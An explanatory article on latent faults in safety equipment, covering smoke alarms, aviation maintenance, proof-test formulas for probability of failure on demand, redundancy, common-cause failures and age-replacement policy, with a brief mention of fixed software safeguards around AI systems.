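# Latent faults and deferred maintenance in safety-critical systems, and in the fixed safety layers around AI

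## What a latent fault is and why safety equipment is prone to it

A latent fault, also called a hidden fault, is an equipment fault that goes undetected when it occurs. The problem is most serious in safety equipment. Fire alarms, emergency generators, relief valves and automatic shutdown systems spend most of their time on standby, when it is hard to tell from the outside whether they still work.

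A smoke alarm with a dead battery is an everyday example of a latent fault. A safety device's protective function is what it must do when a dangerous condition arises. A smoke alarm must sound a horn when smoke reaches it. A demand is an occasion when that function is needed, which for a smoke alarm is a fire. A home may go decades without a fire, and during that time the alarm does nothing that anyone would miss.

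Engineers distinguish a failure, which is an event, from a fault, which is the condition the event leaves behind. If a smoke alarm's battery runs flat one night in March, that is a failure, and the alarm has a fault until somebody changes the battery. If a fire starts in June and the battery is still flat, the alarm does not sound. The probability that the alarm will fail to sound when there is a fire is its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. Aviation documents mostly use "latent failure" where other industries use "latent fault".

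Testing the alarm would reveal the dead battery before June. The standard advice is to press the test button every month, as in UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024), a set of public messages from an American product-testing organization. An engineer would call this a proof test, a planned test that makes a standby device perform its function to reveal faults that ordinary operation does not show. Few tests reveal every fault. If the horn sounds, the battery and the horn work, but the button puts no smoke into the sensing chamber, so the test may miss a fault there. Test coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a given test can reveal.

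Most people do not press the button that often. For the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), interviewers went door to door and tested 1,314 alarms in 985 homes. Among households with smoke alarms, 7 percent tested them at least monthly, 61 percent less often and 33 percent never. The researchers estimated that 16 percent of US households had no working alarm for either smoke or carbon monoxide, though nearly all of those households had alarms. Among households that believed all their alarms would work, 16 percent had at least one with a problem, which comes closer to the idea of a latent fault.

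Real fires give a rough idea of the PFD. According to *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American standards body, alarms powered by the house wiring operated in 94 percent of the fires large enough to trigger them, and battery-powered alarms in 81 percent. These rates imply PFDs of about 6 percent and 19 percent. The true values may well be lower, because fires that a working alarm catches early and the household puts out may never enter the statistics.

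### Evident and hidden functions

When equipment in regular use breaks, the people using it usually find out. A car with a flat tire pulls to one side. Standby equipment gives no such sign, because nobody is relying on its output when it breaks.

F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, two maintenance specialists at United Airlines, built this difference into a method for planning maintenance. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), their report for the US Department of Defense, requires every scheduled task to be justified by the consequences of the failure it addresses. It classes an aircraft function as evident if the crew will notice its failure during normal duties, and as hidden if they will not. The classification therefore depends on what the crew can observe, and adding a warning light can make a hidden function evident. On one fleet of Boeing 747s in the first ten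 months of 1975, crews originated 66.1 percent of all failure reports away from the maintenance base. The other third included faults that mechanics caught early and faults that a crew would not normally notice.

A fault can stay hidden in a device that runs all the time, as well as in an idle one, if the loss of its function changes nothing that anyone can observe. Nowlan and Heap give the example of fire protection in an aircraft engine. The fire-detection system is active whenever the engine runs, but if its sensors fail, the cockpit looks the same as on any flight without a fire. The extinguishing system does nothing until there is a fire, and the crew learns whether it works only then.

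The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a latent failure without reference to the crew's duties. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers, defines it as "a failure that is not detected or annunciated when it occurs", where "annunciated" means signaled, for instance by a light or a message in the cockpit. A significant latent failure is one that would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more other specific failures or events. The agency singles these out because insufficient design standards for latent failures contributed to some past accidents, incidents and service difficulties, according to FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the guidance accompanies.

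### Why the accident needs two events

A hidden fault does no harm by itself. Nowlan and Heap treated this as true by definition, since a failure that directly affected safety would be evident to the crew. But a hidden fault does remove a layer of protection, so one further event is enough to cause harm.

In their example, two items each have a 99 percent chance of surviving a two-hour flight, a very poor figure for aviation that they chose for illustration. If both work at takeoff and they fail independently, both will fail on the same flight about once in 10,000 flights (0.01 × 0.01). If one has already failed at takeoff and nobody knows, the chance of having neither by the end of the flight is the chance that the other fails, or one in 100. The undetected fault makes losing both items 100 times as likely, even though the second item is as reliable as before.

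For a smoke alarm, the second event is the fire. A dead battery is only a nuisance if it fails after the fire, but if it fails before, the family stays asleep. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) reports the NFPA's estimate that working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60 percent. A household with a dead battery has lost roughly that much protection without knowing it.

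How long a fault can stay hidden is therefore central. Exposure time is the longest time a latent fault can exist before a test, repair or replacement removes it. The FAA measures it from one time an item is known to work to the next. If someone presses the test button every month, the exposure time for a dead battery is about a month. In the third of households that never test, a dead battery can stay until someone happens to replace it. Nobody can tell afterwards how long the fault was there. As Nowlan and Heap pointed out, a hidden function fails at an exact age, but people can record only its age when they discover the failure.

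Preventive replacement limits the exposure time without any test. A part is replaced at a set age or condition, before anyone knows it has failed. In the CPSC's 2001 notice *Smoke Alarms in About 16 Million Homes Do Not Work*, the commission's chairman, Ann Brown, advised people to change the battery at least once a year or when the alarm chirps. The yearly change is preventive replacement. The chirp signals a weak battery, so the fault is no longer latent if somebody is at home to hear it. Replacement by age also requires knowing the age, and the CPSC interviewers found that only 51 percent of households were right about the age of all their tested alarms. Whether early replacement helps depends on how the part wears.

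### Unknown, recorded or switched off

Safety equipment that people call "faulty" may be in any of three states, which look alike during an accident but have different remedies.

The fault that nobody knows of is the latent fault proper. A proof test or an automatic warning is what it calls for.

A recorded fault that nobody has acted on is a different problem from a latent one. It needs repair, and further testing adds little. Deferral means putting off a due test, repair or replacement, whether by decision or by failing to decide. It can be as ordinary as never getting around to replacing an old carbon monoxide alarm, which is the reason 11 percent of households without one gave the CPSC interviewers. Deferral can also be deliberate and sound. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain known faults under a document called the master minimum equipment list. Where such a fault affects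 the strength of the structure, the FAA requires the aircraft to meet its structural criteria with the known fault and also after any further failure.

Nowlan and Heap explained when a repair can safely be deferred. If one more failure would endanger the aircraft, the crew must have the present fault fixed before the next departure, but if it would take two more, the repair can wait for a convenient time and place. This reasoning depends on correctly counting how many more failures the aircraft can withstand. A latent fault elsewhere in the system makes that count wrong, because a layer the planner relied on has already failed. A repair that the planner thought could wait a week may therefore be needed before the next departure.

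Some safeguards don't work because someone has knowingly switched them off. In smoke alarms this is more common than a dead battery. In NFPA figures from 2015, batteries were missing or disconnected in 46 percent of cases where alarms stayed silent in home fires, and dead in 24 percent. The leading reason for disconnection was nuisance alarms, typically from cooking. Some of the missing batteries were probably taken for a toy or a remote control, so the 46 percent doesn't count only deliberate decisions to disable the alarm. Where cooking regularly sets off the alarm, a fresh battery won't solve the problem for long, but moving the alarm might.

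A known fault can become latent when the person who knows about it leaves. If a tenant takes the battery out of a smoke alarm and later moves out, the next tenant sees an alarm on the ceiling and doesn't know that it has no battery.

### Latent conditions in organizations

The British psychologist James Reason used "latent" more broadly, to describe weaknesses in management, procedures, staffing or design that lie dormant until they combine with someone's mistake. He called these latent failures in *Human Error* (1990) and later preferred the phrase "latent conditions". Hobbs (2004), in *Latent Failures in the Hangar*, applied the idea to aircraft maintenance, where a mechanic's error may be the symptom of a weakness higher in the organization.

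Alan Hobbs, who had written a book on maintenance error with Reason, argued that time pressure, night shifts and poor documentation are such familiar causes of error that they are hardly latent. He reserved the term for traps in particular tasks. On one twin-engine jet, mechanics have to disconnect the air-pressure lines to a flight computer to reach another component, and sometimes they do not reconnect them. With some wheels, a spacer comes off stuck to the old wheel, and mechanics fit the new wheel without it. Different mechanics make the same mistake, and reprimanding them does not remove the trap.

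A latent fault is a defect in a device that someone can in principle test for, unlike a latent condition, which lies in how people organize the work. The two are often part of the same chain of causes. Hobbs cites a Boeing 747 that flew for seven years after an improper repair to its rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that holds cabin air in at the tail, before the bulkhead failed. The bad repair was a latent fault throughout that time. Whatever led people to do the repair badly and approve it was a latent condition, and it would have remained even if an inspector had found the bad repair in time.

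### Random faults, systematic faults and redundancy

A flat battery is a fault in one unit. Random hardware failures affect individual units at times nobody can predict exactly, and two parts from the same production line may fail hundreds of hours apart. A systematic fault is a fault in design, software or configuration that every identical copy shares. If a manufacturer sets a model's smoke threshold too high, every alarm of that model responds too late from the day it leaves the factory. Replacing the battery, or replacing the alarm with another of the same model, does not fix the fault.

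The FAA makes a similar distinction. It uses "error" for mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, and for wrong or omitted actions by flight crews and maintenance staff. Errors may cause failures, but the agency does not count them as failures. On a strict reading, a wrong threshold in software is therefore not a latent failure in the aviation sense. It is still a latent fault in the wider sense, because it can go unnoticed until the equipment is needed. The agency handles development errors separately, through development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct them.

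Redundancy is the usual defense against random failures. The FAA defines it as more than one independent means of accomplishing a function. Independence matters because a single cause can make several redundant parts fail, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, two smoke alarms whose batteries were installed on the same day may both be dead by the same winter. A systematic fault is an extreme case, because the spare has the same defect as the original.

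Redundancy can also create latent faults. Nowlan and Heap describe controls for the elevator, the tail surface that pitches an aircraft up or down, with one shaft inside another so that either can do the job alone. When one shaft breaks, the other takes over as designed. The pilot keeps full control and feels nothing wrong, even though the aircraft no longer has a backup shaft.

Software doesn't wear out as a battery does, and its faults are mostly systematic. This matters for the safeguards that engineers now place around AI. A safeguard around an AI system is a fixed safety layer if the safeguard's behavior is set by written rules, configuration or hardware rather than learned from data. For example, a payment limit in the software around an AI agent can be a few lines of ordinary code that block any transfer above a set sum, whatever the model outputs.

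## How the chance of an undetected fault grows with time

The longer a standby device goes without a test, the more likely it is to have failed already. For random hardware failures, engineers can calculate how fast this chance grows, and so how much risk a postponed test adds. The usual formulas are in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and in university courses on reliability.

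A shutdown relay is an electrically operated switch that must cut the power to a machine if the machine overheats. Sometimes a relay's contacts weld together, and then it can't cut the power. Nobody notices, because the power is on in normal running anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that this happens at a rate of one in a million per hour. Engineers write the rate as λ, and it covers only the dangerous failures that give no sign. It doesn't include failures that cut the power by mistake, because people notice at once when the machine stops.

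### One relay without tests

With this λ, a working relay has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the next hour. The simplest model keeps the rate constant, so a ten-year-old relay that still works is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. Its chance of surviving one hour is 1 − λ. To survive t hours it has to survive each of them in turn, and the chance of that is 1 − λ multiplied by itself t times, which is very nearly exp(−λt). The chance that the relay has failed by time t is the remainder:

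F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of a fault is about 0.0087 after one year, 0.043 after five years and 0.16 after 20 years. About one in six such relays would be faulty after 20 years without a test, even though their average life is a million hours, or 114 years.

While λt is small, the chance of an undetected fault is close to λt itself, so the curve is almost a straight line. Green and Bell, two British safety consultants, accept this approximation when λt is below 0.1 in their 2017 conference paper *Proof Testing*. The relay's λt takes more than 11 years to reach 0.1.

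### The average between tests

A proof test resets the chance of an undetected fault to zero. The technician triggers the relay and replaces it if it is stuck. The chance then climbs again until the next test, so its graph over time has a sawtooth shape.

The machine may overheat at any point between two tests, so engineers take the average height of the teeth. With τ for the time between tests, the average PFD is

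PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − exp(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − exp(−λτ))/(λτ) ≈ λτ/2

The half is there because the chance of an undetected fault rises from zero in a nearly straight line, so its average is about half its final value. The relay's average PFD is about 0.0044 (one in 230) with a test every year and about 0.022 (one in 46) with a test every five years. The longer wait alone makes the same relay five times as likely to fail when needed.

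Green and Bell work through a similar case with a λ of 1.6 in a million per hour. The PFD is 0.007 with yearly tests and 0.07 with tests every ten years. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels, each covering a ten-fold range of PFD. In their example, testing every two years instead of every year drops the function from level 2 (0.001 to 0.01) to level 1 (0.01 to 0.1). The invented relay would drop from level 2 to level 1 at a test interval of about 2.3 years.

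*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, from Lundteigen and Rausand's course at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that the average PFD is also the share of time for which the device is down. For the relay with yearly tests, that share comes to 38 hours a year, averaged over many relays. Nearly all of them work all year, and the few that a technician finds stuck have been stuck for about six months on average. With tests every five years, that average rises to about two and a half years.

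The relay will pass about 114 yearly tests, on average, before it fails one, so a technician who looks after a single relay will probably never see a failed test. Lundteigen and Rausand give the figures for a component that fails twice as often, which passes about 56 yearly tests before a failure. Even so, a site with 25 of these components can expect a failed test roughly every second year.

### From PFD to accidents

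A stuck relay causes an accident only if the machine overheats while the relay is stuck. The accident rate is therefore the PFD multiplied by the demand rate. Lundteigen and Rausand give this formula for equipment with rare demands in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. Suppose the machine overheats once in ten years. The owner can then expect an accident about once in 2,300 years if the relay is tested yearly, and about once in 460 years if it is tested every five years. A company with 1,000 of these machines would have an accident about every two years with yearly tests, and about two accidents a year with five-yearly tests.

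The multiplication works only if demands are rare, and IEC 61508 sets the limit at one a year. If the machine overheated every day, the next overheating would reveal a stuck relay within a day, so the accident rate could be no higher than the relay's failure rate of about 0.009 a year, or once in 114 years. The same formula would wrongly predict 1.6 accidents a year. A yearly test does very little for such a machine, because a demand almost always comes before the test.

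For the formula to hold, the relay's condition must also be independent of the demand. If the heat that makes the machine dangerous also welds the contacts, the relay will tend to be stuck when someone needs it, and the formula will underestimate the accident rate.

The test and the repair also have to be perfect. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a perfect test reproduces the conditions of a real demand, reveals every hidden dangerous fault and causes no new ones, and that a perfect repair leaves the device as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though realistic enough in some cases.

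Repair time is easier to include. If the machine keeps running without protection during the repair, the average PFD rises by λ times the mean repair time. An eight-hour repair of the relay adds almost nothing. Repair time can matter a great deal offshore, where a crew may need to hire a rig to reach a valve on the seabed. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, such a valve has a λ of 8 per million hours, is tested every six months and takes a month to repair. The repairs add 0.0058 to a PFD of about 0.0175 from undetected faults.

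The same formula gives the risk added by deferring the repair of a known fault. Suppose the technician finds the relay stuck and records it, but the owner runs the machine for another year before anyone replaces it. If the owner always does this, the PFD rises by 0.0088, twice the contribution of all the undetected faults under yearly testing, so most of the risk now comes from the wait for the repair.

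### Two relays where one would do

A designer can fit two relays in series, so that either can cut the power. Now both must be stuck for the machine to stay on. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and the average over the test interval is

PFDavg ≈ (λτ)²/3

With yearly tests this gives a PFD of 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for one relay. But the PFD now grows with the square of the test interval, so testing every five years instead of every year makes it 25 times as high. Calculated risk rises more sharply with delayed tests when a design relies more on independent spares.

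The pair's average PFD is (λτ)²/3. Multiplying the two single averages gives (λτ)²/4, which is a quarter too low because the chance of having failed peaks for both relays at the same time, just before the test. In Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, the same third appears as a downtime. The relay that fails first is down for half the interval on average, but the pair is down only once the other fails too, which leaves on average a third of the interval until the test.

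How long the double fault lasts matters most. In an aircraft example from *Latent Catastrophe*, on the mathematics website MathPages, two hidden faults can each persist for up to 1,400 hours, or 187 flights. Adding a monitor that reacts only when both faults are present and forces a repair before the next flight reduces the average probability of the double fault about 63-fold, although a single fault can still stay hidden for the full 1,400 hours.

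Repairs can undo much of the benefit of a spare. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the PFD of a pair of devices with the same λ and yearly tests as the invented relays, and with repairs that take a month. If the crew disconnects both devices to repair one and the plant keeps running, the repair time adds 0.0015 to the PFD, more than 50 times what undetected faults contribute. Leaving the working device in service during the repair avoids nearly all of this increase.

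Common-cause failures make a bigger difference to the pair. Damp in the cabinet may corrode both relays, or one technician may install both wrongly. The usual way to include this is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each relay's failures hits both relays at once. Those failures act like the failures of a single extra relay with the rate βλ, and no spare protects against it:

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

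With β at 5 percent and yearly tests, the independent part of the pair's PFD is 0.000023 and the common-cause part is 0.00022. Common-cause failures are one in twenty of all failures, but they account for about nine-tenths of the pair's PFD. The pair's PFD is 18 times lower than a single relay's; it would be 170 times lower if all failures were independent.

| Average PFD of the invented relays | Test every year | Test every five years | Increase |
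|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.0044 | 0.022 | 5 times |
| Two relays, all failures independent | 0.000026 | 0.00064 | 25 times |
| Two relays, 5 percent common cause | 0.00024 | 0.0017 | about 7 times |

The seven-fold rise combines a five-fold rise in the common-cause part, which grows in proportion to the delay, with a 25-fold rise in the small independent part. Although its multiplier is smaller, the pair with common causes has the higher PFD at both intervals.

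The result depends strongly on β, and for a long time the oil industry had little data of its own on it. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, a study for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They sorted the failures into independent and shared ones and proposed new values of β between 11 and 20 percent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the industry's data handbook. They concluded that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. Some installations had no common-cause failures at all for certain equipment and others had a great many, so an average may fit no particular plant. If β for the two relays were 15 percent, their PFD with yearly tests would be almost three times the figure in the table.

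### Tests that miss some faults

The yearly relay test may be a quick check in which a technician sends the shutdown signal while the machine is idle and confirms that the contacts open. This test misses contacts that open when the machine is idle but cannot interrupt the full running current. Suppose such faults make up 10 percent of λ, so the test coverage is 90 percent.

The 10 percent have a much longer exposure time. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, faults that the test cannot reveal may stay for the whole life of the system, unless a real demand or a full overhaul comes first. With c for the coverage and T for the time in service without an overhaul, the average PFD of one relay is

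PFDavg ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

Over 20 years of service with yearly tests, the faults the test can detect contribute 0.0039, and the others contribute 0.0088. The total is 0.0127, almost three times what the owner would calculate for a perfect test. If the owner moved to monthly tests, the detectable faults would contribute almost nothing, but the total would still be about 0.0091. Making the test more thorough would reduce the total much more than running it more often.

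Replacing the relay after ten years would also halve the probability of 0.0088, even though a relay with a constant failure rate does not wear out. The old relay may already contain a fault that no test has revealed, and replacing the relay removes that fault.

Rausand and Lundteigen note that "90 percent coverage" can mean two things. The formula assumes that the test can never reveal some kinds of fault. Coverage could also mean that each test has a 90 percent chance of revealing any fault that is present, perhaps because technicians are sometimes careless. In that case, a fault missed one year can be found the next, so few faults stay hidden for long and the relay's PFD is only about 0.0054. An owner can't tell from a coverage figure alone which meaning applies, and over 20 years the two give PFDs that differ by more than a factor of two.

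Engineers often estimate coverage by listing the ways a device can fail and checking which ones the test would reveal. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop from a cross-industry safety group, does this for a shutdown valve. Closing the valve and timing it shows whether it is slow or will not close. But 15 percent of the failures are internal leaks, which need a separate leak test that the example doesn't include, so its coverage is 85 percent. Green and Bell name other common gaps, such as leaving the small pressure-sensing pipes unchecked for blockages or testing a system outside its normal operating conditions.

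Redundancy doesn't remove the problem. The 61508 Association also calculates how often a pressure-protection system would fail if it had three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. With perfect yearly tests, the system would fail on about one in 717 demands. With test coverage of 90 percent for the sensors, 98 percent for the electronics and 85 percent for the valves, it would fail on about one in 295. The valves account for about 75 percent of the PFD with perfect tests and about 80 percent with incomplete tests, which suggests that better valve tests would be the best use of a maintenance budget.

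### Where the formulas go wrong

All of these results depend on λ being constant. In a part that wears, the failure rate rises with age, so a long delay increases the chance of an undetected fault by more than the formulas predict.

The shortcut λτ/2 also becomes less accurate as the test interval grows. For the relay, it overstates the probability slightly. With no test for 20 years, the shortcut gives an average PFD of 0.088 and the exact exponential formula gives 0.083. For a much less reliable device, the shortcut can give a probability above 1, so engineers should use the exact formula. The failure data are a greater worry, because λ may be higher when tests are further apart. An owner who has always tested relays yearly knows only how often they fail under that routine, and some slow damage, such as grease drying out, may never have had time to show.

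Some failures are caused by use rather than by time on standby. A pump that has stood still for months may break because it starts, and it would have broken on that start whether the last test was a month or a year earlier. Analysts give such failures a fixed probability per demand, which does not depend on τ. *Analysis of standby and demand stress failures modes*, a report from the US contractor Science Applications International Corporation, describes how to separate them from failures during standby and warns that misusing the two models can give misleading results.

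The proportion of failures caused by standby stresses rather than demands varies between kinds of equipment. *Time-independent and time-dependent contributions to the unavailability of standby safety system components*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributed about 78 percent of motor-operated valve failures to stresses during standby, and about 63 percent of motor-driven pump failures to the stress of demands. If each device's PFD under yearly testing divided in the same proportions, testing every five years instead would multiply the PFD by about 4.1 for the valve and 2.5 for the pump, whereas the simple formula gives 5 for both.

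Each test places a demand on the equipment, which can wear it out. Martorell, Martón and colleagues (2017) modeled both this damage and the benefits of testing and maintenance in *Unavailability model for demand-caused failures of safety components*. Testing more often is therefore not always better, and the best interval depends on the equipment.

Systematic faults do not follow the exponential curve, in which the chance of a fault rises gradually from zero. If an electrician wires the relay wrongly during installation, the fault is present from the first hour and remains until a test or an accident reveals it. One thorough test at the start would do more against this fault than any later schedule of tests.

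The most common weakness is perhaps the value of λ. According to a SINTEF handbook cited in the trade magazine Control Global, manufacturers' estimates of the dangerous undetected failure rate are often ten or more times lower than reported rates. If the relay's true λ were ten times the assumed one, its PFD with yearly tests would be about 0.043, roughly twice that of a relay whose assumed λ is correct but which is tested only every five years. An owner who tests on time can therefore run a larger risk than one who tests late, if the estimate of λ is far too low.

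Owners can check λ against their own records, but they need a lot of equipment to do so. Green and Bell divide the number of failures by the total operating time. In their example, 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures over ten years, or about 0.2 failures per million device-hours. They recommend this calculation only when there are more than ten failures, and otherwise recommend statistical methods that allow for chance. A plant with 100 of the invented relays would expect about nine failures in ten years, and a plant with five would most likely see none. Seeing none would fit a λ several times higher almost as well as the assumed one.

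## When replacing a working part helps and when it does not

Replacing a part that still works reduces the chance of a failure only if the old part is more likely to fail soon than a new one. The invented relay had a constant failure rate, so its age did not affect its chance of surviving the next hour. Real parts also have a constant rate when failures come from outside events, such as voltage surges, that hit old and new units alike. In many real parts, though, the rate changes with age. It falls when units with manufacturing defects fail early and leave the sound ones in service, and it rises when a part wears, corrodes or dries out.

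The Weibull distribution can describe all three cases. It gives the chance that a part has failed by age t as

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/η)^k)

The scale η is the age by which 63 percent of the parts have failed. The shape k determines how the failure rate changes. Among parts that still work at age t, the rate is

h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1)

The rate falls with age if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is exactly 1, the rate is constant and the formula becomes the exponential one for the relay.

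Suppose a part's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with shape k = 3 and scale η = 10 years. The chance that it has failed is about 12 percent by year 5 and about 40 percent by year 8. Postponing replacement from year 5 to year 8 therefore more than triples the chance that the part fails before it is replaced.

The next table compares a new part with a five-year-old one that still works, for three values of k and an η of 10 years.

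| Chance of failing within the next three years | New part | Working part, five years old |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 (falling rate) | 42 percent | 17 percent |
| k = 1 (constant rate) | 26 percent | 26 percent |
| k = 3 (rising rate) | 3 percent | 32 percent |

With a falling rate, an owner who replaces the old part more than doubles the risk.

### The best age for replacement

Under an age-replacement policy, the owner replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches a set age T, whichever comes first. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan, two American mathematicians, studied such policies in "Planned Replacement" (1962), and later work such as *Age Replacement Under Alternative Cost Criteria* returned to their examples. The usual aim is to choose the T with the lowest long-run cost per year:

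C(T) = [c_p R(T) + c_f (1 − R(T))] / ∫₀^T R(t) dt

R(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that a part survives to age t. A planned replacement costs c_p, and a replacement after a failure costs c_f, which includes any damage or lost production. The numerator is the average cost per part. A part reaches age T with probability R(T) and is replaced at cost c_p; otherwise it fails first and costs c_f. The denominator is the average time a part spends in service, which is shorter than T because some parts fail before that age.

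Suppose a planned replacement of the part with a k of 3 costs $1,000 and a failure costs $5,000. With replacement at five years, the average part costs $1,470 and serves for 4.85 years, or $303 a year, which is almost exactly the lowest possible cost. Waiting until year eight costs $366 a year, and waiting for every part to fail costs $560. If a failure cost only $2,000, the best replacement age would be about eight years, and if it cost $10,000, the best age would be under four. So whether the three-year delay is a mistake depends on both the cost of failure and how fast the part wears.

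With a constant failure rate λ, the formula simplifies to

C(T) = λc_f + λc_p R(T)/(1 − R(T))

The first term is the cost of failures, which T does not affect. The second is the cost of planned replacements, which shrinks as T grows, so the cheapest policy is never to replace a working part. With a falling failure rate, early replacement also adds failures. A finite best replacement age therefore requires a failure rate that rises enough to repay the cost of the planned replacements. If the rate rises without limit and a failure costs more than a planned replacement, there is exactly one best age, according to *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026). A rate that rises a little and then levels off may never justify early replacement.

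A calculated replacement age is only as reliable as the model of wear it is based on. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) compares two models of how infrastructure deteriorates, which give best replacement ages of 45 and 59 years. Sometimes wear is a minor consideration. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) predicts that owners of orbital data centers will often decide when to replace computing modules based on performance per watt.

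### Parts that may already have failed

The cost formula assumes that the owner learns of every failure immediately, but the failure of a hidden function can go unnoticed. Replacing a part that performs such a function helps even at a constant failure rate, as with the invented relay, because it removes any undetected fault.

A hidden function can therefore have a best replacement age without any wear. Suppose a machine has a fire-extinguishing cartridge that nobody can test without firing it, and that the cartridge fails silently at a constant 2 percent a year. A fire breaks out once a century on average and costs $1 million if the cartridge is dead, so running the machine with a dead cartridge costs an expected $10,000 a year, written B below. If a new cartridge costs c_p and the owner fits one every T years, the average PFD is about λT/2 and the yearly cost is about

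c_p/T + BλT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when T = √(2c_p/(λB)), which is 3.2 years if a cartridge costs $1,000. At that interval, cartridges and expected fire losses together cost the owner about $630 a year. If nobody ever replaced the cartridge, the expected loss would rise toward the full $10,000 a year.

If a perfect test existed and showed that the cartridge worked, replacing it would gain the owner nothing.

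### The case for leaving parts alone

As United Airlines lengthened the time between overhauls, its analysts plotted failure rate against age for many aircraft components to check that reliability was not suffering. Nowlan and Heap reported that 89 percent of the items had no wear-out zone, contrary to airlines' earlier belief that all equipment wears out. No age limit could improve the performance of these items. Another 5 percent became steadily more likely to fail with age but had no identifiable age at which wear-out began. Only 6 percent had a pronounced wear-out age. That group included the 4 percent that followed the "bathtub curve" of many textbooks, with frequent early failures, a long flat stretch, and then wear-out.

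Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* breaks down the 89 percent. The largest group, 68 percent of all items, had a failure rate that started high when the items were new, then fell and leveled off. Another 14 percent had a constant rate throughout, and 7 percent started low and rose quickly to a constant level. These are shares of the items studied, so they do not measure the share of failures that age caused.

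Nowlan and Heap attributed the result to complexity. A tire or a brake pad has few ways to fail, and all of them become more likely with use. A jet engine has many, and each tends to occur at its own age, so engine failures are spread out over time. Of 50 new engines of one type, 21 failed before 2,000 hours. Their average age at failure was 861 hours, but the failures did not cluster around that average.

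They also calculated the effect of an overhaul limit on this type of engine. Without a limit, a million hours of operation would bring 552 failures, each requiring a workshop visit. With an overhaul at 2,000 hours, failures would fall to 416, but 302 working engines would also go to the workshop, making 718 visits in total. On direct costs alone, the limit would save money only if a planned overhaul cost less than 45 percent of a repair after failure.

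Overhaul can also do harm. Nowlan and Heap found that in many cases it raised the overall failure rate, because the overhauled item went through a new period of early failures. In *Oh! rings*, a column for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the American aircraft mechanic Mike Busch describes how this happens with seals. To reach a seal, a mechanic has to loosen fittings that were not leaking, and may nick or twist the new seal or tighten a fitting to the wrong torque. An inspection afterwards may not reveal the damage.

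The US Navy lengthened many submarine overhaul intervals in the early 1980s. Tim Allen, an analyst in its submarine maintenance planning office, reported on 52 types of submarine component in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. Most of the components in which he found no wear-out had previously been overhauled twice as often. For these components, at least, the longer intervals had brought no visible rise in failures.

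One engineer in the office examined a rule requiring crews to replace the hydraulic cylinders of torpedo tubes every 160 months. He found no link between age and failure for the cylinders that work the slide valve, and similar results for the others. Regular pressure and timing tests already gave enough warning of leaks, so he deleted the rule. Reliabilityweb puts the avoided cost at $2.3 million for that class of submarine.

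### What the fleet figures leave out

The share of items that wear out varies a lot between fleets. Broberg's 1973 aircraft study found no wear-out in 92 percent of items, close to United's result, but the Navy found more aging at sea.

| Share of item types | No wear-out | Gradual rise with age | Distinct wear-out age |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines aircraft | 89 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
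| US Navy surface ships, 1982 | 77 percent | 3 percent | 20 percent |
| US Navy submarines | 71 percent | 17 percent | 12 percent |

Allen attributes the high share of wear-out on surface ships partly to corrosion by seawater. Early failures differ even more between the studies. They appeared in 72 percent of United's items but only 8 percent of the submarine components, probably because the Navy runs its equipment through long trials before the records begin. An owner who applies the 89 percent figure to a chemical plant or a hospital assumes that its equipment ages like an airline's did in the 1960s and 1970s.

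The method can also hide wear. Most of the submarine analyses reset a component's age only at a planned overhaul, so an old component with newly repaired parts still counted as old, and its good performance made age look harmless. Reliabilityweb gives the example of a desurger, a device that smooths out pressure surges. Its failure rate rose gently under this method, but when the analysts also reset its age after some of the repairs, the rate rose sharply at 133 months because a rubber bladder inside was wearing out. Allen also classed a component as aging only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, the rate takes 33 years to go from 10 to 20 percent, so some components that aged slowly were probably classed as not wearing out.

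A whole assembly can therefore have a flat curve even if a part inside it wears out at a predictable age. Nowlan and Heap made the same point, and recommended putting the age limit on that part and leaving the rest of the assembly alone.

A more basic difficulty is that replacing parts early prevents anyone from learning whether they needed replacing. If everyone replaces a part at year 5, nobody has any record of how it behaves at year 8. Allen warns that his results cover only the ages observed, and that failures which threaten safety may appear only in older equipment. He favors extending an overhaul interval rather than abolishing it where a failure would affect safety and no inspection can give warning.

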